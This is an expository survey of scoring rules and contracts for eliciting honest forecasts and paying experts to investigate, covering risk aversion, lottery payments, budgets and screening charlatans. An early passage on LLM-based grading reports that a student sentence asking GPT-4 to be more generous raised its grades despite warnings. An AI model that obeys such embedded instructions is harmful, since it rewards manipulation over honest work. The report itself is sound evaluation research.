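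Instructors often care more about a student's written comments than about her numbers, but scoring rules are harder to apply to comments. Wu and Hartline use a language model, a program trained to read and write text, to turn the comments into a list of claims.

1. The model reads the instructor's reviews of all the submissions for one assignment and summarises them as a list of points, such as "the induction step is correct".
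2. It marks whether each instructor review agrees or disagrees with each point. The share that agree becomes the prior for that point.
3. It reads the student's review and marks each point as "agree", "disagree" or "not mentioned". Silence counts as "I don't know", which is treated as a report of the prior.
4. An ordinary proper scoring rule compares the student's marks with those of the instructor's review of the same submission.

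This method assumes that a student either knows the answer on a point or knows nothing beyond the prior. If so, honest reporting is optimal when the model reads everything correctly. Wu and Hartline also prove that, even if the model misreads her, a student who hasn't looked at the submission can't expect to earn more than she would by writing "I don't know". The model turns whatever she writes into some fixed set of marks. For all she knows, the submission she was given is equally likely to be any of those for the assignment, and the priors are the actual frequencies across those submissions. Under a proper rule, therefore, no fixed set of marks has a higher expected score than reporting the priors.

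Asking a language model for a grade directly offers no such protection. Wu and Hartline had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare student reviews with the instructor's. Adding a sentence that told the model to be slightly more generous raised its scores by an average of 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they had warned it to expect such tricks.

The guarantee covers students who don't look at all, but the easy-question problem remains because a student might glance at a submission and comment on its length or typing errors without following the proof. Wu and Hartline group the points into topics and score only the two topics with the most points, on the assumption that topics with more points take more work to judge. That is a plausible rule of thumb, but it would fail if a topic had many trivial points.

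They tested the method on the two algorithms classes and a graduate class of 12 students. The table shows how closely several ways of scoring the written reviews matched the ranking of students by overall course grade. The last two columns use only the two selected topics, and the final column counts the student's best point within each topic.

| Class | Instructor's scores | GPT-4 asked for a grade | Average over points | Best point in each topic |
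|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, first class | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Algorithms, second class | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Mechanism design (graduate) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Both versions matched course grades better than the instructor's scores for the reviews did. The classes were so small that the differences could easily be chance, and course grades reflect general ability as well as care in reviewing. The method also needs a capable model. With the older GPT-3.5, the averaged version's correlation with the instructor's scores fell from 0.65 to 0.18 in one algorithms class and to 0.11 in the other, mainly because GPT-3.5 summarised the reviews poorly.

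In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the conversion into claims but fit the scoring rule to the instructor's grades. Each point has six possible payments, since the student can agree, disagree or say nothing, and the instructor can agree or disagree. A computer searches for the payments that best match the grades while keeping honest reporting optimal. On one assignment, the fitted payments barely changed with what the student said about clarity, and varied much more with what she said about the correctness of the solution.

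Across 22 assignments from the same two algorithms classes, the fitted scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the instructor's grades for individual reviews. Averaging unfitted V-shaped scores gave 0.29, and counting only the single best point gave 0.21. Each assignment supplied only about 23 reviews, so these results depend heavily on how well the fitted rule carries over to new reviews. The rule is also fitted to match the instructor's grades, not to reward effort, so if the instructor tends to grade thin reviews generously, the rule will do the same as far as properness allows. And because it adds up separate scores, a student who works out one difficult point earns only that point's share.

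All of these methods need an instructor's review for comparison. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) instead proposes scoring a review by how well it helps a language model predict what another reviewer wrote about the same work. One version narrows the gap in reward between low effort and no effort, so more of the reward depends on careful reading. The theoretical guarantees require the model's predictions to be accurate enough.

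## What strong incentives cost

The rules so far suit an agent who cares only about her average payment, but most people also care how much it varies. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay is $100 times her quadratic score. If she reports 75%, she gets $93.75 after a success and $43.75 after a failure, or $81.25 on average. If she reports 50%, she gets $75 either way. A cautious enough analyst prefers the certain $75, so she reports 50% instead of the 75% she believes.

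Milder risk aversion moves the report only part of the way toward 50%. Liu and Saona assume exponential utility, under which a person's dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. An analyst with this kind of utility might value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $41.50. Under the quadratic rule, she does best by reporting 70% when she believes 75%.

Raising the stakes makes this worse, because she has more to lose. The table shows results for the same analyst as the maximum payment grows. The last column is for a different contract, which pays the maximum if she names the outcome correctly and nothing otherwise. That column shows the most she would spend on research that moves her belief from 50% to either 75% or 25%.

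| Maximum payment | Her report when she believes 75%, quadratic rule | Most she would spend on research, paid for a correct call |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 74% | $2.52 |
| $100 | 70% | $26 |
| $1,000 | 56% | $100 |

An analyst who didn't mind risk would report 75% in every row and would spend up to a quarter of the prize on the research, or $250 in the last row. The cautious analyst will never spend more than $100, however large the prize. Research cuts her chance of winning nothing from one half to one quarter. When the prize is very large, she cares about almost nothing except that chance, and a certain loss of $100 is as bad for her as doubling the chance, so spending $100 on the research would cancel its benefit.

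Caution can also strengthen the incentive slightly. If the maximum payment is $100, the research is worth $25 to someone indifferent to risk. She will pay slightly more for it, because it makes her payment safer as well as larger on average. Liu and Saona find that the incentive, as a share of the maximum payment, rises from 0.25 to 0.263 for an agent like her, then falls towards zero as caution increases further. An extremely cautious agent considers only the worst case, which is getting nothing whether or not she does the research.

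### Adjusting the payments for caution

If the principal knows how risk-averse the agent is, he can change the payments so that honesty is best for her. Liu and Saona replace each payment s with e^(−θs), where θ measures her risk aversion. This value falls as the payment rises, but more slowly at higher payments, just as an extra dollar matters less to her when she already has a lot. She picks the report with the lowest average value.

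For any given report, that average is a straight line plotted against her belief, so the picture from the ordinary theory applies, but upside down. A rule is proper for this agent if its transformed payments are the heights, at probabilities 1 and 0, of lines that touch a positive concave curve from above. To design a rule, the principal draws such a curve, reads off the heights and converts each height A back into money with s = −ln(A)/θ.

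With payments measured in units of $100, the analyst in the example has θ = ln 2, so her transformed payment is 1 if she receives nothing and ½ if she receives the full amount. Converting the quadratic rule this way changes her options.

| Report | Original payments: success, failure | Adjusted payments: success, failure |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $93.75, $43.75 | $91.25, $35.61 |
| 50% | $75, $75 | $67.81, $67.81 |

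The safe report now pays less, and an analyst who believes 75% does best by reporting 75%. But the adjustment must match her attitude to risk. If she were indifferent to risk, she would exaggerate under the adjusted rule and report 83%.

A principal who doesn't know the expert's attitude to risk can do little with money payments alone. Liu and Saona prove that, apart from some freedom in how to pay for reports of certainty, only two kinds of rule are proper for every degree of risk aversion. One is a flat fee. The other is a version of the zero-one rule, which pays more for a correct guess than for a wrong one, so the principal learns only whether the expert's probability is above or below one half.

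The rule that gives the strongest incentive for effort still has its corner at the prior, as in Li and colleagues' result for risk-neutral agents. The argument is the same with the curve flipped upside down, since replacing the concave curve with two straight lines that meet at the prior never weakens the incentive. The payments depend only on the prior and θ, so the principal still doesn't need to know how informative the evidence will be.

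Suppose the rain forecaster, whose charts move her forecast from 30% to either 10% or 50%, can be paid at most $1,000 and values a 50% chance of $1,000 at $415. The V-shaped rule that is best for someone indifferent to risk makes the charts worth $143 to that person but only $111 to her. The best rule for her pays as follows.

| Forecast | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Above 30% | $1,000 | $485 |
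| Below 30% | $0 | $1,000 |

The charts are now worth $168 to her, but the principal pays her an average of $821 when she uses them, instead of $443. If an agent is indifferent to risk, the principal can leave out any bonus that depends only on the weather, because it doesn't affect her incentive. If she is cautious, paying her extra on dry days can strengthen the incentive, partly because it insures her when she backs rain and is wrong.

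### Paying in lottery tickets

The principal can avoid estimating θ if he rewards the agent with chances of winning a prize. Hossain and Okui (2013) describe a simple method in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. The agent reports a probability, and the experimenter later calculates her squared error. A computer then draws a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and she wins a fixed prize if her error is below that number.

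Her chance of winning is 1 minus the squared error, which is the quadratic score. If she believes an event is 75% likely, she has an 81.25% chance of winning if she reports 75% and a 75% chance if she reports 50%. Because she can only win or lose, even a cautious analyst wants only the best chance of winning, which she gets by reporting honestly.

Edi Karni proposed a related scheme in 2009. The experimenter draws a random number and compares it with the agent's reported probability. When the report is at least as high as the number, the agent wins the prize if the event happens. Otherwise, she gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning the prize equals the number drawn. An honest report ensures that she gets whichever option she thinks is more likely to win. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), an earlier version of their article, Hossain and Okui find Karni's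 scheme harder to extend to other quantities, such as an average or a median.

Lottery tickets also solve the effort problem. Liu and Saona show that each payment under their best rule for a yes/no event is the amount the agent would accept in place of a particular lottery ticket. They also show that the chances of winning don't depend on θ, so the principal can pay her in these tickets instead and give the strongest incentive without knowing how cautious she is. In the rain example, he would replace the $485 payment with a 57% chance of $1,000. Her incentive stays at $168, and his average cost rises only from $821 to $843.

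All this requires the agent to prefer a higher chance of the prize and to reason correctly about chances that depend on both the event and a random draw. She must also have no other stake in the event. An analyst whose shares in the company will lose value if the launch fails may understate its chance of success so that she is paid more if it fails. Hossain and Okui report that Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1995 that no scoring rule can elicit such a person's probability unless the principal knows her utility function completely.

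Experiments on lottery payments have given mixed results. Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink reported in 1999 that lottery payments failed to make people neutral towards risk and did worse than money. Hossain and Okui later told 153 students in Japan how many balls of each colour an urn held, then asked them to report the chance of drawing a given colour. The students' reports were closer to the true probability under lottery payment than under the quadratic rule. Each student faced both rules, but Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result when each person faced only one.

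Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, measured how often people truthfully reported a known probability under lottery payment. When participants had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants were truthful throughout. One likely reason is that misstating a probability by ten percentage points lowers the chance of winning by only one point, so people who misunderstand the rule or dislike extreme numbers have little reason to correct their reports. Paying in lottery tickets removes one motive for shading a report, but it doesn't strengthen the incentive to be exact.

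Another remedy is to correct the reports instead of changing the payments. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the experimenter first use the quadratic rule to ask each person about events with known probabilities. If someone says 70% when the true chance is 75%, the experimenter treats her later reports of 70% as 75%. Hossain and Okui object that this takes time and that people may treat the practice questions differently from the real ones. Correction also comes too late to affect effort. If an analyst expected her caution to eliminate the reward for research, she will have done none, and correcting her report will only recover the belief she formed without it.

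### What the agent earns when she cannot lose money

Caution aside, a principal may have to overpay simply because he can't take money from an agent who gets the answer wrong. Suppose each outcome has a prior probability of one half, and evidence that costs the agent c points to the right outcome with probability q. The principal pays w for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. With the evidence, she expects qw − c. By guessing, she expects w/2. She works only if

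w ≥ c/(q − ½).

At the smallest such payment, working and guessing are equally good for her, so if she works she earns w/2 beyond the cost of her effort. This surplus is her rent. In the table, the cost of effort is 1.

| Chance that the evidence is right | Payment for a correct call | Expected pay | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 100 | 51 | 50 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
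| 100% | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A principal must pay far more for weak evidence than it costs the agent to gather. An agent whose evidence is right 60% of the time wins the prize only slightly more often than a guesser, who wins half the time, so the prize must be large for the difference to cover her cost. If gathering the evidence costs her 1, the prize must be at least 10, and the principal pays at least 6 on average. If the evidence would improve his decision by 3, he does better without it, although both of them could gain if he could watch her work.

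A badly chosen rule raises the rent further. Under the quadratic rule, evidence that is right 60% of the time adds only 0.01 to the expected score, so the principal would have to pay 100 per point to cover an evidence-gathering cost of 1. The agent could then report 50% and collect 75 without gathering any evidence.

An entry fee, like the one considered earlier for the rain forecaster, would remove the rent. With 60% evidence, a prize of 10 and a fee of 5, the agent would just break even whether she worked or guessed. A slightly larger prize would make working the better choice.

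But the agent may not have the money for the fee, or the law may forbid employers from charging for a job. She may also doubt that the principal will pay out when she wins. And a cautious agent would want compensation for the risk, since after the fee and her costs she has a 60% chance of gaining 4 and a 40% chance of losing 6. According to Liu and Saona, Whitmeyer and Zhang show that a principal who hires a risk-averse expert cannot do as well as if he could observe her effort, because a contract that makes her learn also exposes her to risk.

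If the principal would have to offer the agent 5 just to get her to take the job, he can sometimes avoid any extra cost from the rent by making that money depend on her forecasts instead of paying it as a fixed salary.

### Spending a fixed budget

A budget can limit each payment or the average payment, and the two limits favour different tasks. In one example, two pieces of evidence each cost the agent 1, and payments can't fall below zero.

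| Prior and evidence | Largest payment needed | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, moving to 40% or 60% | 10 | 6 |
| 90%, moving to 80% or 100% | 18 | 2.80 |

A principal who can never pay more than 10 at once can afford only the first, while one who can spend at most 3 on average can afford only the second. The second offers 18 if the answer turns out to be "no", or 2 if it turns out to be "yes". The large prize costs little on average because "no" is unlikely, so an agent who hasn't looked seldom wins it. Liu and Saona limit each payment because a limit on the average alone would allow enormous payments in improbable cases.

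The logarithmic rule is hard to use under either arrangement if the agent can't be charged, because its penalties have no limit. The principal can forbid reports below 1% or above 99% and add enough to every payment to bring the lowest up to zero. If he then scales the payments to a maximum of $1,000, the launch analyst expects $851 for reporting 50% without research. Her interviews, which move her belief to 20% or 80%, raise her expected payment by only $42, compared with $90 under the quadratic rule and $300 under the V-shaped rule. The gain is small because most of the range of payments is used to distinguish very small probabilities, which she never reports. Restricting reports to between 10% and 90% raises the gain to $88, but then the principal can't tell a 10% chance from a smaller one.

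The buyer must also decide how many questions to reward. Suppose he has $1,000 for a hundred separate questions, and research on each costs the forecaster $5 and raises her chance of a correct call from 50% to 80%. If he pays $10 per correct call on all hundred, research raises her expected pay by only $3 per question, less than it costs her, so she does none. If he announces that only 50 of the questions count and pays $20 per correct call, research raises her expected pay by $6 per question, so she researches all 50.

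Spreading the payment across questions works better when effort comes in small units and the first few are the most informative. In the coin model of Neyman and colleagues, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the payment, so moving all the money to half the questions, which doubles the payment on each, would reduce the error on those questions by only 16%. The principal would lose far more on the other half, where the forecaster would have no reason to flip the coin. The principal should therefore concentrate the money if research is all-or-nothing and spread it if a little work already helps.

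Experimenters often ask many questions and pay for one, drawn at random afterwards. This spreads the incentive across all the questions, whereas announcing in advance which ones will pay concentrates it on those. A risk-neutral agent treats a one in a hundred chance of a $1,000 question as a $10 question, but a risk-averse agent treats it as worse. The analyst in the earlier table reports 74% when each of a hundred unrelated questions pays up to $10, but 56% when one random question pays up to $1,000, because any question that counts does so for the full amount. Contests that reward only the best of several forecasters also put large sums on a single result.

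### Whether higher stakes buy accuracy

Even a principal who can afford high stakes benefits from them only if the extra effort improves the answers. In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested whether it does with 1,236 students in Nairobi. A correct answer could earn a student either 130 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30, or 13,000 shillings, more than the median student's monthly income. The researchers assigned the two levels at random by session. Each student had already answered a different kind of question for no bonus.

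The tasks were standard tests of errors in reasoning. In one, students estimated the chance that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram. They were told that 1% of women screened have it, and that the test is positive for 80% of women with the disease and 9.6% of women without it. The answer is about 7.8%, but most people give a much higher number because they neglect how rare the disease is. In another, students answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer, such as what a ball costs when a bat and ball together cost 110 shillings and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. In a third, they chose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and in a fourth, they estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number.

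The students took the large bonus seriously. They spent 39% longer on each question than students with the small bonus. Their answers hardly improved.

| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Change with the large bonus, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +10 |
| Rare-event problem, stated in probabilities | 11% | −3 |
| Rare-event problem, stated in frequencies | 25% | +8 |
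| Card problem, abstract | 19% | −5 |
| Card problem, about drinking age | 59% | +3 |

Only the first change was statistically significant. The irrelevant number influenced estimates as much under the large bonus as under the small one. The samples were large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the two abstract problems, but only gains of more than 18 points on the problem stated in frequencies. When Enke and colleagues asked 68 economists and students to predict the results, the average forecast was a 25% improvement from the small bonus to the large one.

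Presenting the problems differently improved students' answers more than offering them a month's income did. Students answered the rare-event problem correctly more than twice as often when it was stated in terms of 10 women in every 1,000 and came with a diagram, and they solved the card problem far more often when it was about checking ages in a bar. Enke and colleagues conclude that people often struggle to find the right way to look at a problem, and that extra effort doesn't easily help them find it.

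This is weaker evidence about paying people to gather information than it may seem, because the students had everything they needed for the mammogram problem on the screen and could only think longer. A person who flips a coin more often learns more about it almost automatically. But a forecaster must also combine what she finds with what she knew before, and high stakes did not correct the students' mistakes in that step. If an analyst treats one encouraging interview as proof, a larger bonus may lead her to do more interviews and make a more extreme mistake. The director may do better to spend the money on showing her how often similar launches succeed.

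### When the principal wants the old belief

Sometimes the person asking doesn't want the agent to learn anything. A company that surveys shoppers about a new product wants to know what the public believes now. If the survey pays well for accuracy, the people in the sample may look up reviews before they answer, and their reports will no longer represent everyone else's beliefs. Economists have the same problem when they ask subjects for their beliefs to explain the subjects' choices elsewhere in an experiment.

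In *Robust scoring rules*, Tsakas (2020) calls a rule robust if it makes it best to report honestly and to learn nothing first. Such a rule must reward accuracy enough to discourage lying but not enough to make research worthwhile, so the gain from each available piece of evidence must be smaller than its cost.

Take a quadratic rule that pays a fixed amount minus β times the squared error. Suppose the cost of learning is κ times the fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Near a belief of 50%, weak evidence raises expected pay by β times the variance of the posterior and costs about 2κ times that variance. Learning is cheapest, relative to what it earns, at 50%. So the rule is robust at every belief if and only if

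β ≤ 2κ.

If κ is $10, for example, it costs a shopper $6.93 to learn for certain the answer to a yes-or-no question with 50-50 odds. At that κ, the company can set β as high as $20 without giving anyone a reason to investigate.

Tsakas proves that a robust rule exists whenever the cost of learning is the expected reduction in some strictly concave measure of uncertainty. For some of these measures, no quadratic rule is exactly robust, because learning costs almost nothing when beliefs are extreme. Even then, the experimenter can scale down any strictly proper rule until the reports are as close as he likes to the beliefs people held before he asked. He doesn't need to know each person's costs if he has a reasonable idea of how they are distributed. The same results hold when people are paid in lottery tickets.

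Smaller payments also give the shopper less reason to report her belief exactly. With β at $20, she loses 20 cents if she misstates it by ten percentage points, and if learning is easier, the company must reduce even that loss. A V-shaped rule with its corner at the shopper's belief would be a poor choice for the survey because, under entropy costs, some learning would be worthwhile to her however little the rule paid. As evidence gets weaker, her gain from it shrinks in proportion to the distance her belief moves, while its cost shrinks with the square of that distance.

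## Contracts that pay an expert to investigate

A principal who buys as much research as his budget allows may pay more for it than it is worth to him. Most of the rules so far create the strongest possible incentive within a fixed limit on payments. But a principal with a decision to make will compare what better information adds to his profit with its cost. He may then buy less research than he could afford, or even accept some worse decisions because they make the expert cheaper to motivate.

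### Buying precision from a forecaster of unknown skill

In *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, Osband (1989) considers a planner who needs a forecast of the mean of an uncertain quantity. The forecaster can make her estimate more precise at a constant cost per unit of precision, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of her error. The planner cannot verify the precision or its cost. He wants to minimize the sum of his planning losses and his payments to her.

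Imagine a city that must order road salt before the winter. Each unit of squared error in the forecast costs the city $100,000. Let it pay the forecaster a fee minus B times the squared error. She then does best to report the mean of her beliefs, because the mean minimises the expected squared error. If her precision is h and each unit costs her c, she expects to lose B/h in penalties and ch in effort, and the total is smallest when

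h = √(B/c).

No research can remove the part of the error that comes from the weather itself, but the fee can cover that part. If B is $100,000, she bears the city's whole loss and chooses the precision the city would choose if it did the research itself.

The quadratic form suits this problem because a given level of precision takes her the same effort whether she expects a mild winter or a hard one. The reward for precision should therefore also be the same at every forecast. Only a quadratic rule ensures this, because its expected-score function has the same curvature everywhere.

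The city doesn't know c. Suppose a unit of precision costs a skilled forecaster $1,000 and an unskilled one $4,000, and the two kinds are equally common. A fee high enough to attract the unskilled forecaster overpays the skilled one. The city could let forecasters sort themselves by offering a choice between a fee of $34,100 with the full penalty and $28,300 with half the penalty. A skilled forecaster is willing to take the first contract, and an unskilled one prefers the second. Or the city could ask two forecasters to bid for a single contract, hire the lower bidder, and pay her the fee the other asked for.

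| Arrangement | Planning losses plus payments |
|---|---|
| City knows the forecaster's skill | $30,000 |
| One contract for everybody | $38,700 |
| Choice of two contracts | $38,300 |
| Two forecasters bid for one contract | $33,500 |

Sorting saves the city very little, because a skilled forecaster must still earn as much as she could by posing as an unskilled one. Bidding removes that surplus whenever her rival is skilled too, and it gives the city two chances to find a skilled forecaster. Osband also found in his own model that self-screening tends to be much less valuable than competition.

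### Why a choice of payments beats a single scheme

In an example studied by Zermeño Vallés, a gambler lets his expert choose between a payment if the Celtics win and a payment if the Lakers win. A more ordinary contract has a single payment scheme, under which the expert's pay depends on the gambler's bet and on who wins. She can then change which team's win she is paid for only by changing his bet.

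To see what this costs him, suppose each team has a 50% chance of winning, but the odds make the Celtics the better bet whenever their chance is above 38%. Research costs the expert $80 and puts the Celtics' chance at 20%, 40% or 90%, each equally likely. Without research, the gambler backs the Celtics. Research improves his bet only when it puts their chance at 20%, which happens a third of the time. Switching to the Lakers is then worth $1,800 on average, so the research is worth $600 to him.

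He can let her choose a team and pay her $300 if that team wins. She would be right half the time without research and 77% of the time with it, so research raises her average pay from $150 to $230, an increase just large enough to cover her cost. If she finds that the Celtics have a 40% chance of winning, she tells him to back them but chooses the Lakers for her own payment.

Under a single scheme, the expert must expect to earn more by recommending the Celtics when they have a 40% chance of winning, even though the Lakers are more likely to win. Her prize for a winning bet on the Celtics must therefore be at least one and a half times her prize for one on the Lakers. But the larger Celtics prize also tempts her to skip the research and recommend the Celtics every time. To get her to do the research, the bettor has to raise the prizes to $720 for the Celtics and $480 for the Lakers.

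A cheaper option is to accept some bad bets. If he pays her $300 for any winning bet, she will recommend the Lakers even when they have only a 40% chance of winning. Each such bet loses him $200 on average, and she recommends one a third of the time.

| Contract | His bet when the Celtics' chance is 40% | Her average pay | His gain from research, after paying her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scheme, every bet right | Celtics | $440 | $160 |
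| Single scheme, some bets wrong | Lakers | $230 | $303 |
| Choice of payments | Celtics | $230 | $370 |

Zermeño Vallés shows that if extra effort has diminishing returns in a fairly strong sense, the best menu needs at most three different pairs of payments. The third pair, if the principal uses it, pays the same amount whatever happens.

Even with a menu of contracts, a company may want to distort its decision when some choices prevent anyone from learning the outcome. If the company turns a project down, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so an expert who advises against it must receive a flat wage. Suppose the project has a 40% chance of success before any research and is worth undertaking above 60%. The company pays the expert $60 if she advises against it, or $100 if she recommends it and it succeeds. She recommends it only above 60%, and a finding of 80% earns her $20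 more on average than not investigating. Cutting the wage to $50 raises that gain to $30, but she then recommends the project at any chance above 50%, including when it isn't worth undertaking.

A small distortion of this kind is usually worthwhile, because undertaking a project whose chance of success is just below the break-even point loses almost nothing, and even a slight distortion strengthens the incentive to investigate. A menu adds nothing in this example because the wage and the prize already go with different decisions. If the project looked worth undertaking before any research, a menu would usually help again. Without one, the company might do best to turn down some good projects, even though it would then not learn whether they would have succeeded.

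### Choosing exactly what the expert learns

In these examples, the expert does either a fixed piece of research or none. A real expert can choose what to look into and when to stop. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) let the expert choose any information structure whose posteriors average to the prior. More informative research costs more, and she can report whatever she likes. They prove that the principal can still get her to acquire any information he wants, short of complete certainty, and to report it honestly.

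The contract uses tangent lines, like the scoring rules at the start, but these are tangent to the expert's cost curve. Suppose the launch analyst starts at 50%, and her research costs the average of $10,000 × (x − 0.5)² over the beliefs x she might reach. The director wants research that ends at 20% or 80%, which costs the analyst $900. He draws the tangents to the cost curve at those two beliefs and reads off their heights at 0% and 100%.

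| Report | If the product makes a profit | If it makes a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2,100 | −$3,900 |
| 20% | −$3,900 | $2,100 |

An analyst who researches until she is 80% certain expects to be paid $900, which exactly covers her costs. If she stops at 70%, she spends $400 and expects to be paid $300. If she continues to 90%, she spends $1,600 and expects $1,500. She expects to lose $100 either way because the line showing her expected payment touches the convex cost curve at 80% and lies below it everywhere else. The line and the curve have the same slope at 80%, so the last bit of certainty adds as much to her expected payment as to her costs. If she does no research and reports 80% anyway, she expects to lose $900.

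The same construction works with more than two outcomes. Once the principal chooses the posteriors he wants, the expert's costs determine how much more one report must pay than another in each outcome. The principal can then adjust the payments only by adding or subtracting an amount that is the same for every report, though it can vary with the outcome. Whitmeyer and Zhang contrast paying for information with paying for ordinary work, where some levels of effort may be impossible to induce when nobody can observe them.

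The director in this example pays $900 on average, the same as he would pay if he could watch the research. Economists call that benchmark the first best. He can achieve it for any information short of certainty if the expert is indifferent to risk and can bear losses, even if she can resign after seeing her findings. The textbook solution to moral hazard is to sell the whole project to the agent for a fixed fee. That generally fails here, because an expert who discovered that the project was bad would back out.

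However, the analyst must be able to lose $3,900. If her pay can't fall below zero, the director has to add $3,900 to every payment, so she gets $6,000 for a correct call and nothing for a wrong one. The table shows how her rent grows as he asks her to learn more.

| Beliefs that the research leads to | Payment for a correct call | Average pay | Cost of the research | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
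| 40% or 60% | $2,000 | $1,200 | $100 | $1,100 |
| 30% or 70% | $4,000 | $2,800 | $400 | $2,400 |
| 20% or 80% | $6,000 | $4,800 | $900 | $3,900 |
| 0% or 100% | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |

The rent costs the director nothing extra if he has to offer her that much anyway to take the job, so he can still reach the first best when the research he wants is modest compared with her other opportunities. Cheaper research has the same effect, because if learning costs a tenth as much, every figure in the table also falls to a tenth.

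Now suppose a successful launch earns the company $20,000, a failed one loses $20,000, and the analyst has no other job. If the director can pay up to $10,000 and wants the strongest incentive, he offers all of it for a correct call. She then finds out the answer for certain, which is worth $10,000 to him on average, and he pays her the same $10,000. He does better to offer $5,000. She then stops investigating once she puts the chance of success at 25% or 75%. On average, that is worth $5,000 to him and he pays her $3,750, so he keeps $1,250.

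If the analyst is risk averse, no contract that gets her to do research can achieve the first best, because the director must compensate her for the risk in her pay. If she must commit before starting, she does no better than she would elsewhere. If she can resign after seeing her results, she usually does better, because the director may find it cheaper to leave her a surplus than to expose her to more risk.

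All of this assumes that the outcome eventually becomes known and that payment can depend on it. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, works out what a principal can still get an expert to do when payment can depend only on a noisy signal of the outcome.

### A share of the profit, with two corrections

The tangent construction starts from the information that the principal wants. Clark and Reggiani (2021), in *Contracts for acquiring information*, start from the decision and ask what the contract looks like when neither side can gain without the other losing. In their model the expert has a limited capacity for research, and the best contract pays

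share of profit − amount that depends on the outcome − distortion.

In their example, an investor chooses between a safe asset that returns 5 and a risky one that returns 10 if prices rise and nothing if they fall. The chance of a rise is one third. Without more information, he would take the safe asset, but he has an adviser who can investigate.

He first finds the smallest share that makes her use all of her research capacity. Any larger share would only raise her pay. If 20% is enough, she would earn 1 from the safe asset, and 2 or nothing from the risky one. He then deducts the lowest payment she could get in each outcome. When prices rise, that is the 1 from the safe asset, so he deducts 1. When prices fall, it is zero from the risky asset, so he deducts nothing. She then earns 1 if she chose the better asset and nothing if she didn't. The deduction doesn't weaken her incentive, because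 it depends only on prices, which she can't affect.

The distortion appears only if the investor wants to pay the adviser less than this. She will then do less research, and he tries to lose as little of it as possible. He can't punish wrong choices further because they already pay nothing, so he changes other payments that influence the same research. The right changes depend on how learning about one outcome affects the cost of learning about another. When the cost is proportional to the fall in entropy, he adds a fixed charge or bonus to each decision. The adviser pays a charge for decisions likely to leave her with nothing and receives a bonus for decisions likely to leave the investor with nothing.

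Carroll's principal, who doesn't know all the research his expert could do, also pays a share of profit with an adjustment for the outcome. Because the two results rest on quite different assumptions, the profit share and adjustment are more credible than the distortion. The investor also needs detailed knowledge of his adviser's costs to calculate the distortion.

### Experts and charlatans who hold the same beliefs

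A principal may not know whether the person he is hiring can investigate at all. The contract in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* pays the expert a fee and fines her if an outcome she has ruled out occurs. This deters a charlatan who judges the contract by its worst case. In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, a 2026 revision that replaces the earlier work, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) ask what happens when the charlatan has beliefs of his own.

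They prove that if experts can't learn anything new, any contract that every expert would accept also appeals to every charlatan. Learning makes some screening possible. Suppose one theory gives a drug a 75% chance of passing its trial and a rival theory gives it 25%. An expert can spend 50 on a pilot study that points to the correct theory three times in four. The contract pays her 360 but fines her 800 if the outcome she rules out occurs.

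An expert who runs the study and rules out the result it points against will pay the fine three times in eight. After subtracting the expected fine of 300 and the study's cost of 50 from her fee, she expects 360 − 300 − 50 = 10, whatever she believed beforehand, so she accepts. A charlatan who thinks the drug has a 50% chance expects 360 − 400 = −40 and refuses, because he can't improve on that belief as an expert could.

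But a charlatan who believes the drug has a 70% chance will rule out failure, expect to gain 120, and accept. This contract deters only charlatans whose belief lies between 45% and 55%. With a fee of 1,560 and a fine of 4,000, the range widens to 39–61%. Larger fines can widen it almost to 37.5–62.5%, but no further, because the expert's own study is wrong too often.

No contract can attract experts and deter every charlatan. Any belief that an expert might hold, before or after her research, a charlatan might hold too. If charlatans expected to lose money at every such belief, no finding could make the contract profitable for an expert. So charlatans who admit to themselves that they don't know will decline the contract, but confident ones will accept it, and they may be more dangerous. The principal also needs an upper limit on the cost of research, because if it could cost any amount,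 no single fine would be large enough to make every expert investigate.

A principal who hires several experts can compare their forecasts. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019) describes a contract that sets these forecasts against one another. Informed experts accept it, but uninformed experts who dislike uncertainty refuse because they can't tell how much their rivals know.

### Paying only for proof

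Verifiable evidence changes the problem because a charlatan can't invent it. In *Brave New Data*, Zou (2026) studies a buyer who must decide whether a claim is true. His examples include companies that hire software developers and mathematicians to check or write test problems for AI models. The expert privately estimates the chance that the claim is true and reports her estimate. She then looks for proof either that the claim is true or that it is false. She can hide a proof but can't forge one.

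The buyer wants the expert to look for proof of the answer she thinks less likely, since finding it would change his decision, but she would rather look for proof of the more likely answer, since she is more likely to find it and get paid. If he based the rewards on her estimate of how likely each answer is, she could misreport it to get the terms she preferred. Zou proves that the buyer loses nothing if he ignores her estimate when setting her pay and pays only for proof.

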